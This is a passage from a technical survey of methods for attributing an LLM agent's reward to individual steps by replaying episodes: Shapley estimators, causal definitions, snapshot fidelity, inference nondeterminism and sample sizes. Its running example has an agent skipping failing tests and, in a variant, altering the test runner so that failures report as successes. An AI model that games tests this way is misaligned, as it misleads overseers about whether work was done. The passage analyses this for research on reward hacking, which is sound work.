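Mingxuan Li, Lee and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, reduce the number of replays by using each one to update the estimates for all steps. Their method picks a random set of steps to replace and simulates the episode under these rules:

- At a step in the set, draw an action from a *baseline policy*, a chosen standard of comparison such as random behaviour or the agent's own habits.
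- At any other step, repeat the recorded action if the environment is in its recorded state. Otherwise, let the agent choose again.
- If both state and action match the record, reuse the recorded result. Otherwise, let the environment produce a new one.

The original reward minus the simulated reward is the loss from replacing that set. Each loss then enters the estimate for every step, with a positive weight if the step was in the set and a negative weight if it wasn't. For a set of k steps in an episode of T steps, the weights are:

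- for a step in the set: 1 / [T × C(T − 1, k − 1)]
- for a step outside it: −1 / [T × C(T − 1, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Summing the weighted losses over all sets gives exactly the Shapley value. If the program uses a random sample of sets instead, it also divides each loss by the probability of drawing that set. It draws very small and very large sets most often, since these have the largest weights.

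If every step needed its own M simulated episodes, the work would grow with T² × M, because each simulation is up to T steps long. Sharing the simulations across steps reduces this to T × M, so the estimator runs in time linear in T. M can still be large. Li, Lee and Bareinboim used 4,096 simulations for a 13-step task in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. That is half as many simulations as there are subsets of 13 steps (8,192).

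The method also has trouble when the reward requires a long chain of correct actions. In a test with chains of up to 25 actions, random replacements nearly always broke the chain, so most simulations ended with no reward. The estimates became noisier as the chain grew. Long agent episodes could well require such chains.

In the key-and-door task, the credit each step gets depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is random behaviour, all 13 steps get similar credit, because a random agent would probably fail at any of them. If the baseline is an agent that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them anyway. Under both baselines, picking up the key gets about as much credit as opening the door, so the method can give proper credit to a step that earns no reward itself but makes a later reward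 possible.

The estimator requires a simulator that can return to earlier states. It also assumes that chance events are independent between different states and actions, which rules out a hidden factor that affects several possible actions at once, such as the unseen coin in Zhang's example with buttons A and B. In the environment where A always gives a reward and B gives one only on tails, an agent that pressed A on heads would have got nothing from B with the same coin toss, so the effect of pressing A was 1. Under the independence assumption, the simulation tosses the coin again for B, and the estimated effect averages one half.

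In a small grid world, a simulated episode can leave the recorded path and later return to a recorded state, where the recorded actions resume. This will hardly ever happen with a language-model agent, because its state includes everything it has read. Nearly every step after the first replacement would then be a new choice, even if the method counts it as unreplaced. Shah's program avoids this by forcing the recorded action, but that action may make no sense in the new situation.

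For agents that search for information, *CASI* (2026) combines stored search results into different sets and scores each set without running the searches again. This takes little compute, but as with any replay of recorded actions, the stored results can't show what else the agent would have searched for.

### Effects that pass through later decisions

An action can affect the outcome by changing the environment and by changing what agents do next. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate the two. In one of their simulations, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. They estimate that a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have led to success with a probability of 82%. The calculation compares three cases:

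- **A:** the original run, which scores 0.
- **B:** the clinician makes the different choice and everything afterwards responds to it, which scores 0.82.
- **C:** the clinician's original choice stands, but both later act as they would have acted in B. This scores about 0.374.

The part of the effect that passes through later decisions is C − A, or 45.6%, and the part that passes through the patient's condition is B − C, or 54.4%.

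A recorded-action replay is a fourth case, D, which changes the first action but keeps all later actions as recorded. Triantafyllou and colleagues found in a grid world that D − A and C − A don't generally add up to the total, so D − A can't be assumed to be the environment's part.

The bug fix in the original example episode shows why. Suppose that without it, the agent would skip all five failing tests and still get a reward of 1. A and B are then both 1. C is also 1, because skipping five tests works whether or not the agent fixed the bug. Calculated through C, the environment's part and the agent's response are both 0. D is 0, because the recorded actions skip only two tests, so calculated through D, the environment's part is −1 and the agent's response is +1. A total effect of zero can therefore include a loss that the agent would have made up for.

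When several agents respond to an action, Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide among them the part of its effect that passes through their decisions. They checked 8,728 alternative actions in failed sepsis treatments, where the agents were a clinician and an AI. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect through both agents, but the separate effects through each often didn't, with discrepancies of up to 95%.

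The shares of credit can still be surprising. In the grid world, a language model gave instructions to two other agents. When the researchers made one of them pick up a different object, the language model told it to deliver the object elsewhere. The language model got no credit for this, because its instructions don't change the environment directly. A developer who wants to know which agent made the decision may think it deserves some. The method also relies on assumptions about how chance events would have turned out under other actions, and the researchers acknowledge that these assumptions often fail in practice.

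### Which route actually earned the reward?

In the variant episode, replay shows that either route could have earned the reward, but not which one did. Philosophers call such a case *overdetermination* if two sufficient causes both operate, and *preemption* if one operates and prevents the other, the backup, from operating.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a standard example of preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. A simple removal test therefore doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause.

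The definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl also uses facts about what happened along the way. In Halpern's later version, a researcher may keep any of these facts as they actually were while changing the suspected cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If the researcher keeps that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw wasn't a cause, because removing it makes no difference whichever of these facts are kept fixed.

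Applied to the variant, the answer depends on how the agent changed the test runner:

- **The runner reports success without running the tests.** The real test results never reach the checker. If that stays fixed and step 7 is missing, the checker has no success to accept. Step 7 was a cause, and steps 3, 4 and 5 were backups.
- **The runner runs the tests and turns any failure into a success.** No test failed, so it had nothing to turn. If that stays fixed and step 3, 4 or 5 is missing, failures reach the checker. These three steps were causes, and step 7 was the backup.

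Every subset of steps earns the same reward in both versions, so removing steps and measuring the reward can't distinguish them. The Shapley values are also identical. To tell the versions apart, a researcher has to look at what the checker and the test runner did, for instance in their logs.

Without such facts, steps 3 and 7 together are a cause under Halpern's later version, and each is only part of one. Under the original version, each is a cause by itself. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and the verdict can change with the facts a researcher includes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) rejects the verdict on Suzy and Billy and holds both equally responsible, because nobody chose for Billy's rock to miss the bottle.

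### Fair shares and responsibility

The case for the Shapley value is that it alone meets certain conditions for dividing a total fairly. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) lists three: the shares add up to the total, relabelling the agents doesn't alter their shares, and an agent whose contributions grow never gets a smaller share. But none of these conditions depends on which route produced the total.

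Another measure is Chockler and Halpern's *degree of responsibility*, which is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the step. In the variant, step 8 gets 1, while steps 3, 4, 5 and 7 get 1/2 each, because removing one other step makes any of them decisive. Steps 3 and 7 therefore tie, although the Shapley value of step 7 is six times that of step 3. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that such numbers may be useful for ranking causes even if the values themselves have no meaning, but here the two measures rank the steps differently.

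*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that the Shapley value may assign more blame to agents who do more of the work, which can conflict with ordinary ideas of responsibility.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, ask whether credit should go only to those whose work a creator used, or also to those who offered another way to the same result. They prove that under Shapley's four conditions, the unused alternatives cannot affect credit, given what each group contributed to the version the creator chose. However, a creator may then earn the most credit by choosing the least valuable version.

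Their result leaves open how to define those contributions. A researcher who values every subset of steps by replaying it also counts the backup route, and gets 0.55 for step 8, 0.30 for step 7 and 0.05 for each of the others. If the researcher counts only the route that actually led to the reward, the shares depend on what the runner did. If it never ran the tests, steps 7 and 8 get 0.5 each. If it ran them and found no failures to hide, steps 3, 4, 5 and 8 get 0.25 each, and step 7 gets nothing.

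## How is an earlier state restored, and how is the replay checked?

To test step 5 of the original example episode, a researcher has to restore the sandbox to its state after step 4, with the bug fixed and the configuration file unlocked. If the restored sandbox differs from the original, that difference may also change the reward. *Replay fidelity* is how closely an unedited replay reproduces the original run.

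The methods for keeping a replay faithful to its recording come from record-and-replay debuggers such as RR. O'Callahan and colleagues put much of their work into catching the less obvious ways a replay can diverge from the recording. Some processor instructions read a time counter, so RR intercepts them and records the value. It runs only one thread at a time, because threads running simultaneously could finish in a different order on replay. It also stops programs from sharing memory with the sound and display servers, which could write to that memory without RR detecting it.

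But RR only repeats the recorded run. During a replay, it copies the recorded results into the program's memory instead of opening files. A counterfactual replay departs from the recording at the changed step, and from then on the agent needs real files.

### Ways back to an earlier state

The most direct way to restore an earlier state is to start a fresh sandbox and re-execute the recorded prefix. This works if the environment responds the same way every time, which Canale and Soulis check by comparing every observation byte for byte. It is slow for long episodes and can fail without an error message. For instance, an installation command might fetch a newer version of a package than it did originally.

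A researcher can also save snapshots of the sandbox during the original run and load one later. This avoids re-executing anything, but a snapshot contains only what the snapshot software was written to save.

A third way is to cut off the recorded conversation at the chosen step and let the model continue from there. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was enough for early text-based tasks, where only the agent's history had to be undone. But a coding agent deletes files and installs packages, and shortening the conversation doesn't undo those changes. If the example agent resumed before step 5 in a sandbox left over from the finished run, it would find the tests already skipped.

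The fourth way is to serve recorded results. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a system that restarts the agents' software and intercepts each call to a model or tool. Until the replay reaches the changed step, SymTrace returns the recorded result if the call matches the record in position and content, and stops if it doesn't. From the changed step on, calls go to the real model and tools.

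Returning recorded results keeps the prefix from varying, but it doesn't perform the actions. In the example, the recorded output of step 3 would show a successful edit while the bug was still in the project, so the test run in step 6 would fail. Luan and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to cases where someone also resets or restores the relevant outside state.

### What has to match

Whichever way a researcher chooses, these things have to be the same as in the original run:

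- Files and running processes, which also have to match each other. Dong and colleagues explain that if a system restores only the files, a process may still remember contents that are no longer on the disk. If it restores only the process, the process may find files that have changed since.
- Databases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, ran into a trap in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for e-mail, payments, music and so on. They copied saved database files back, but AppWorld went on using the databases it held in memory and gave no error.
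- Clocks. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that bases a decision on the "current timestamp" without recording the time. After a restore, the same words refer to a later time.
- Random-number streams. Programs usually take random numbers from a fixed sequence that depends on a starting number, the *seed*. The seed has to match, and so does the position in the sequence.
- Network services. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the replayed one with a code that means "too many requests".
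- The history that the agent sees, including its instructions and the descriptions of its tools, apart from any intended edit.

The checker can also disturb the comparison. Liu and Lu (2026) found in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* that after AppWorld's checker had run, the export function could read from the wrong copy of a database. Comparing databases at that point would have rejected ten matching replays, so it is safer to save the final state before the checker runs.

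### Fast snapshots

DeltaBox is a sandbox that saves and restores files and processes together. In Dong and colleagues' coding workloads, a step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the process memory on average, so copying everything at each step is wasteful. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of the file system and adds an empty layer on top to collect later changes. To restore them, it switches back to the old layers. It saves a process by making a frozen duplicate that shares memory with the original until one of them writes to that memory.

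Restoring a state this way took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 milliseconds if DeltaBox had already discarded the frozen duplicate and had to load the process from a saved image. Two existing sandboxes that save whole virtual machines took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds. Copying the files and re-executing the earlier actions took 14.2 seconds. About half of that time was spent on the actions, and most of the rest on restarting the agent and reloading its indexes. Saving a state in DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds, but it caused no delay because it happened while the agent was waiting for the model's reply. At these speeds, a researcher can save a snapshot after every step.

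DeltaBox doesn't restore the operating system's kernel or any files outside the task's repository. This could matter in studies of reward hacking, because an exploit may alter a file elsewhere on the machine, and the change would remain in later replays in the same sandbox.

### E-mails, payments and mocked tools

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent e-mail or a payment. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. After a restore, the agent repeats the transfer but generates a different reference ID, so the bank accepts it as a new payment. *ACRFence* lists reports of problems with repeated side effects in 12 agent frameworks.

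Some requests, such as downloading a package, are harmless to repeat. For the others, Dong and colleagues suggest transactions on the service's side, holding outputs back, or compensating actions such as refunding a payment. *Safe to Resume?* also recommends a durable record of which effects have already happened. Choosing whether to save the state before or after a payment isn't enough, because one order can duplicate the payment and the other can leave it unsent.

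In research, simulating the outside service is usually easier. Canale and Soulis's simulated retailer records refunds and e-mails only as entries in its data, so restoring the data undoes them. Shah uses *mocked* tools (stand-ins for the real ones) and does not cover real tools with side effects.

The loss of realism is clearest when the stand-in only returns recorded results. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, recorded six incidents in which an agent's tool did something unsafe, such as selling 1,000 shares when the request was for about $1,000 worth. They added a safeguard to each tool, then generated 192 small changes to the tools' code to test whether replays would detect them. When every result came from the record, the replays detected none, because the tools never ran. When the tool ran live on the recorded request, the replays detected 51 of the 82 changes that affected its behaviour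 on that request. The other 31 altered only details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label.

Replacing a real tool or checker with a mock is a particular problem for studying exploits. An exploit relies on a flaw in the real one, and a mock written to imitate the intended behaviour probably won't have the same flaw.

### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a snapshot that looks perfect is good enough for replay. They wrote snapshot software for AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents that can make tool calls fail at random. They took snapshots at 24 points, one third and two thirds of the way through tasks at two difficulty levels in each of six domains. A script that knew the right answers made the tool calls instead of a language model, with up to ten attempts at each call.

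The researchers compared states by their *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from each snapshot. With random failures switched off, restored copies had identical hashes in every state tested. The hashes also changed in all 45 cases where the researchers deliberately altered one field, so they could detect changes in the snapshot. But they can't detect differences in anything the snapshot leaves out.

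They then switched on the failures at a rate of 5% or 20% and gave each restored process the same seed as the live run. The table shows how many of the 24 states had continuations that diverged.

| Comparison | 5% failures | 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Live run and a second run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by re-executing the prefix | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot | 9 | 20 |
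| Five restored snapshots with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a snapshot with the random stream's position saved | 0 | 0 |

The snapshots did not save the position in the random number stream. If the live run had used 40 random numbers before the snapshot, its next tool call would use the 41st, but a restored copy with the same seed would start again at the first. The restored copies therefore have the same tool failures as one another, but not as the live run. Re-executing the prefix avoids this problem because it uses the first 40 numbers again.

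The copies diverged from the live run in 38% and 83% of states, close to the 45% and 84% expected if they had used unrelated random numbers. Without seeds, five copies of the same snapshot had disagreed with each other in 17 and 22 states, which was a sign of the error. Seeding made the copies agree with each other, but they still diverged from the live run.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose these figures as their main result only after also seeing the results of a version that used one seed for all 24 states. That version gave 18 and 24 divergences, so the choice did not exaggerate the problem.

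The final grade was the same in every comparison because the script kept retrying until it succeeded, so comparing only rewards would have wrongly suggested that the snapshots were faithful. A language model might react to an unexpected failure by changing its plan, which could well affect the reward, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this.

### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a *replay certificate* with any claim based on replay. The certificate is the measured rate at which continuations from restored states agree with a reference run when nothing has been edited and a fixed policy chooses the actions. The reference run is either the live run or a separate re-execution of the prefix. Researchers set the required rate in advance.

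Continuations from the original and restored states can agree in two ways. *Exact agreement* means that they are identical when they use the same actions and random numbers. *Distributional agreement* means that they produce each result equally often when the random numbers differ. Testing for distributional agreement requires running repeated continuations from both states and setting a limit on how far the rates may differ.

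Measuring a removal effect from a single recorded-action replay requires exact agreement, because one stray tool failure could change the reward. Distributional agreement is enough when success rates are averaged over many fresh continuations. It may also be the only kind of agreement available when the model runs on someone else's servers, since the model's output may vary even with the same seed.

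A snapshot can fail the exact test without being biased. In the version without seeds, restored snapshots diverged from the live run in 11 states at the 5% failure rate, while a second live run diverged from the first in 13. At 20%, the counts were 19 and 18. So restoring a snapshot led to divergence about as often as running the task again. These counts don't show that restored and live runs follow the same distribution, which would require many runs from each state.

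Comparing restored copies with one another is still useful, because the edited and unedited runs have to start from the same state for the edit to be the only difference between them. But the seeded copies in the table would have passed this test even though their tool failures differed from those in the episode the researcher wanted to explain. A placebo replay has the same weakness if the researcher compares it only with the edited replay.

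### Have other researchers measured replay fidelity?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that no such certificate has been published for any of the earlier methods they examined. Shah proposes reporting how often replayed actions match the original ones, but gives no figure. Min and colleagues, who studied how agents cope with summaries of their own history, re-executed prefixes at 590 points in AppWorld and checked a hash each time. But they computed the hash from the task and the recorded code, so it would have matched even if the code had produced a different state.

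Luan and colleagues had published a partial measurement three months earlier, so the claim needs some qualification. In 1,608 replays of 536 failed runs, every recorded result that SymTrace reused passed its check. This is limited evidence of accurate replay, because SymTrace stops at any mismatch and 71% of the runs reused only two or three recorded events. It is more informative that 81% of the unedited replays ended in the same failure as the original run, compared with 68% of complete reruns. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and the researchers did not compare the underlying states.

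Liu and Lu, who cite Pakhomov and Nijkamp, compared those states directly. They re-executed all the recorded code from 71 failed AppWorld runs, without a model. A replay passed if the printed outputs, the database changes, and the checker's verdict and test counts all matched the original in two attempts. Of the 71 runs, 42 passed when they set one seed at the start, and 68 passed when they reset the random-number generator before every interaction. They could not determine how the original software had handled its random numbers.

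Most of the 26 extra passes had failed the first time only because of text. In 25 of the 29 rejected runs, the first mismatch was in the expiry time of a login token. Of these, 24 still produced the right database changes and verdict, and the other was too slow to finish. In the remaining four, the outputs and verdict matched but the databases differed, including in password-reset codes and text messages. As in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, checking only the verdict would have missed the problem.

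Even a replay that passes all these checks can differ from the original run in ways that affect later actions. Liu and Lu ran the same short program in two restored copies of one run, both of which had passed. The program logged out, then tried to change a playlist using an earlier login token. The change succeeded in the first copy and failed in the second. In the first copy, repeated logins had produced 20 different tokens, so the earlier one still worked after the logout. In the second, as in the original run, every login had produced the same token, and logging out cancelled it. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, which a database comparison doesn't cover.

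Rejecting replays that fail the check can also remove most of the long episodes, where replay is most needed. With one seed set at the start, only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions passed, compared with 38 of the 47 shorter ones.

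## What can be concluded when the agent or the environment behaves randomly?

Restoring the sandbox exactly guarantees only that a replay starts from the same state. In a fresh continuation, the agent makes new choices, and its tools may fail at different moments. An agent that once skipped two failing tests may repair them the next time, from the same state. The original run and a fresh continuation are therefore each one sample from many possible runs.

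### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software that runs it normally picks one at random. At *temperature* 0 the software always picks the most probable token, but the same prompt still often gets different answers. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments at temperature 0 with fixed seeds. Models behind a provider's API reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run locally.

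Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order varies because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the usual routines split up their sums differently depending on the batch's size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but the lab found that the usual routines give identical results for identical inputs.

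The lab gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With *batch-invariant* routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a speed test on a smaller model, these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26 seconds.

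Such differences can grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how rounding differences in early tokens can lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought. Agents are presumably even more sensitive to them, since one different command can change everything an agent reads afterwards.

### How far has deterministic serving come?

vLLM and SGLang, the two open-source programs that many researchers use to serve models, both adopted batch-invariant routines within a year. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. In the early versions, a single request that required determinism could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, according to *LLM-42* (2026), and *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%.

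By November 2026, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had removed most of that slowdown by keeping the fast routines and fixing only the few values through which the batch influenced the choice of routine. The system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. It also reproduced randomly sampled runs bit for bit from a seed. With the standard settings, changing only the server load had altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems.

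Exact replay also requires the model's calculations to match those in the original run. The model originally produced its actions token by token, but in a replay it reads the recorded history in one pass, which can involve different arithmetic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the scores from which a model picks its next token. For a Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in all 384 comparisons, while one configuration of SGLang's deterministic mode matched in 3. For a Gemma model, every production mode tested had mismatches. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, but it means that exact replay isn't guaranteed. The paper's own system matched in every test but was slower than the default modes.

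None of this helps a researcher who can only use the model through a provider's API. Shah notes that some frontier models no longer accept a temperature setting, and the blog tianpan.co (2026) reports that Anthropic's API has no seed setting.

Even with perfect determinism, one continuation wouldn't be enough. Determinism guarantees the same answer only when the prompt is the same, and editing a run changes the prompt. The agent would then take one of several possible paths, and a trivial difference in wording might have led it to take another.

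### How many continuations does a comparison need?

The quantity to estimate is a difference between two averages, each taken over n fresh continuations:

effect = average reward with the original action − average reward with the change

If the reward is always 0 or 1 and the true success rates in the two arms are p₁ and p₂, the 95% confidence interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

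With 16 continuations per arm and success rates near one half, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the arms is 1.96 × √(0.25/16 + 0.25/16) = 0.35, so an observed difference of 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

To plan an experiment, a researcher also wants a good chance of noticing an effect that exists. For an 80% chance (80% *power*), the number needed per arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

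For success rates of 55% and 45%, this gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

| Continuations per arm | 95% interval | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | ±0.35 | 0.44 |
| 50 | ±0.20 | 0.27 |
| 100 | ±0.14 | 0.19 |
| 390 | ±0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,570 | ±0.035 | 0.05 |

These figures are for success rates near one half, which is the worst case. If a change turns near-certain success into near-certain failure, a handful of continuations is enough to detect it. If 24 continuations all fail, the true success rate is below about 12%, with 95% confidence. Averaging over several alternative actions also narrows the interval a little. In Haiyue Zhang's ALFWorld design, each batch had 16 continuations for the original action and 64 for the four alternatives together, which narrows the interval from ±0.35 to about ±0.27.

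Canale and Soulis used only five continuations per arm. That is reasonable for comparing models by their average score over 62 failed runs, as they did, though even those averages had intervals of about ±11 points. Five continuations give little information about a single run. In one example, a model proposed changing the amount of a refund. The agent then succeeded in none of five continuations, compared with three of five after the original refund. The score is −60 points, but a split this uneven would still occur about one time in six if the change made no difference.

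Testing every step can also produce false positives. If 60 steps have no effect, about three of their 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance. A safer approach is to pick promising steps in a first round and then estimate their effects from new continuations.

### Why the recorded reward can't be the baseline

The first arm is needed even though the original run already has a reward. Researchers usually choose a run because it succeeded or failed, so its reward is a poor guide to what usually happens from that point. In the example episode, listing the files seemed to have an effect of 0.4 because the recorded reward was 1, while the agent succeeds only 60% of the time when it starts afresh. A placebo replay of that step would also average about 0.6, so the estimated effect would correctly be about zero.

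Canale and Soulis measured how large this error can be. They picked a random step in each of their 62 failed runs, repeated the agent's original action at that step, and let the agent continue. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo for comparison, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

This happened even though they had tried to keep only stable failures. For a failed run to qualify, the agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They then repeated the action just before the first irreversible one five times, continuing from there each time, and kept the run only if at most one continuation succeeded. Successful runs had to pass the opposite test. Of 143 candidates, 103 remained, and only 3.5% of the continuations from the remaining failed runs succeeded.

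Part of the gap between 3.5% and 27.7% is probably due to luck in the selection, because a run with a true success rate of 30% would pass the test about half the time. The true success rate may also differ between steps, so a placebo should start from the same step as the change it is compared with.

An agent may usually succeed where it appeared to fail. In 210 attempts by Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent, Canale and Soulis found only three failures that met the two-out-of-three rule. When they replayed these, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time.

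### Finding the step that secured the reward

Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, uses the recorded outcome as its baseline. Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so the program looks for the point of commitment, identified as the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero.

This rule works when one step decides the outcome, but less well when an agent secures the reward gradually. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, and each raises its chance of success by 5 percentage points, from 50% at the start to 100% at the end. All ten steps contributed equally, but redrawing step 10 gives an effect of 0.05, because the agent restarts from a 95% chance of success, while redrawing step 1 gives an effect of 0.50, because it restarts from 50%.

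Which step the rule picks then depends on the number of continuations. With a simple *bootstrap* interval, which a program obtains by repeatedly resampling the observed results, at least four continuations have to fail before the interval excludes zero. That gives the following chances:

| Step redrawn | Effect | Chance of being picked, 16 continuations per step | Chance of being picked, 100 continuations per step |
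|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1% | 74% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 7% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 19% | Under 1% |
| 7 | 0.20 | 29% | Almost 0 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 26% | Almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 13% | Almost 0 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 4% | Almost 0 |

With 16 continuations the rule most often picks step 7, and with 100 it usually picks step 10, though neither step contributed more to the reward than the others. A researcher who runs more continuations of the same episode will tend to get a later step, and could easily mistake it for a more precise answer.

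A placebo baseline fixes this by comparing continuations that repeat the original step with continuations that redraw it. The agent makes all later choices afresh in both arms, so the average reward after repeating the step, minus the average after redrawing it, is that step's own contribution to the chance of success. In the gradual case, this difference is 0.05 for every step. But detecting a difference that small can take well over a thousand continuations per arm.

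### How often are outcomes settled gradually?

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's chance of success changed during 47 failed attempts to fix real software bugs. They restarted the agent from many points in each run, using about 331 continuations per run, and called a failure a *cliff* if the largest single drop in the chance of success made up at least half of the total loss. Seventeen failures were cliffs, and the other 30 were *erosion*, with the loss spread over several steps. All 47 came from tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so the split may be different for easier or harder tasks.

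Erosion makes it hard to name a single step. When Shen and colleagues repeatedly simulated their procedure on the curves they had measured, it found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. They put more trust in the *point of no return*, the earliest step from which they could show that the chance of success stayed below 15%, and they found one in every run. This resembles Shah's point of commitment, but its threshold is fixed, so more continuations make it more precise instead of moving it steadily later.

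Their continuations also had to finish within the original limit of 100 steps, and 31% of them ran out of steps. When the researchers allowed a fresh 100 steps at each restart in ten of the runs, the largest drop moved by more than three steps in four of the ten. So a drop late in a run may partly reflect how few steps were left.

*Before the Fall* sets the chance of failure from each prefix against the chance of failure from the start. If the agent would probably have failed anyway, no later step deserves the blame. A *Delta Minimal Failing Prefix* is roughly the shortest prefix that raises the chance of failure by at least a chosen amount, delta. The study used 120 office tasks, such as managing calendars and refunds, with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 agents. It sorted 25 natural failures into three groups:

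- In 13, some later prefix made failure clearly more likely.
- In 5, the agent was already likely to fail from the start.
- In 7, replays gave unstable results.

The study also planted mild faults in the evidence, memory or arguments of 50 runs. Only 7 of these runs had a prefix after the start that clearly raised the chance of failure, while 20 were failures from the start and 23 were unstable. So replay often can't trace a failure to a particular point, even when researchers know they planted a fault.

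The same comparison works for successful runs, using the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. In the gradual example, a delta of 0.25 picks out the first five steps, which raise the chance of success from 50% to 75%. A delta of 0.40 picks out the first eight. The answer still depends on delta, but the researcher chooses it openly and in advance.

### Sharing random draws between the two arms

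A researcher can reduce the number of continuations by giving both arms the same luck. If a tool fails at the same moment in both, the failure can't be mistaken for an effect of the change. For a pair of runs with rewards A and B,

variance of A − B = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is zero when the two runs use independent draws. If sharing the draws makes the runs tend to succeed or fail together, the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy. Sharing doesn't change the expected value of the difference. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) applies this to simulated firefighting, where both runs can use the same random draws for the spread of the fire. When they did, the measured credit was the same for every sampled draw in 196 combinations of situation and agent.

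Sharing random draws doesn't always help. Suppose action A wins only if a hidden coin lands heads, and action B wins only if it lands tails. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.5 when each action gets a separate toss. With a shared toss, exactly one action wins, so the difference is always +1 or −1 and the variance doubles to 1. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives a condition under which shared draws help in training agents, and a counterexample showing that they don't always help.

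Starting both arms from the same seed isn't enough either. If the edited run makes one extra tool call, that call uses up a random number, and every later call gets a different number from the matching call in the original run. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations, where a change in who gets infected shifts the random numbers for everything that follows. The remedy is to attach each number to a particular event, such as "third call to the payment tool", instead of taking the next number in a sequence. A restored snapshot then doesn't need to include the position in the random stream, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots had left out.

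*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to the model's own randomness. It used the *Gumbel-max* method of picking tokens, which adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The method gives every token exactly its intended probability. Two branches that use the same random numbers and have similar token probabilities will usually pick the same token.

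Each random number is assigned to a turn, a line within the turn and a position within the line. If a line is longer in one branch, both branches use the same random numbers again from the start of the next line. Surio and colleagues tested this on agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Using shared instead of independent draws reduced the percentage of decisions whose credit had the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%.

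The more closely the paired outcomes agree, the fewer continuations are needed. If their correlation is 0.8, the variance falls by 80%, so detecting a 10-point difference takes about 80 continuations per arm instead of 390. The reduction is largest for decisions that hardly change what follows, because the two branches then stay mostly identical.

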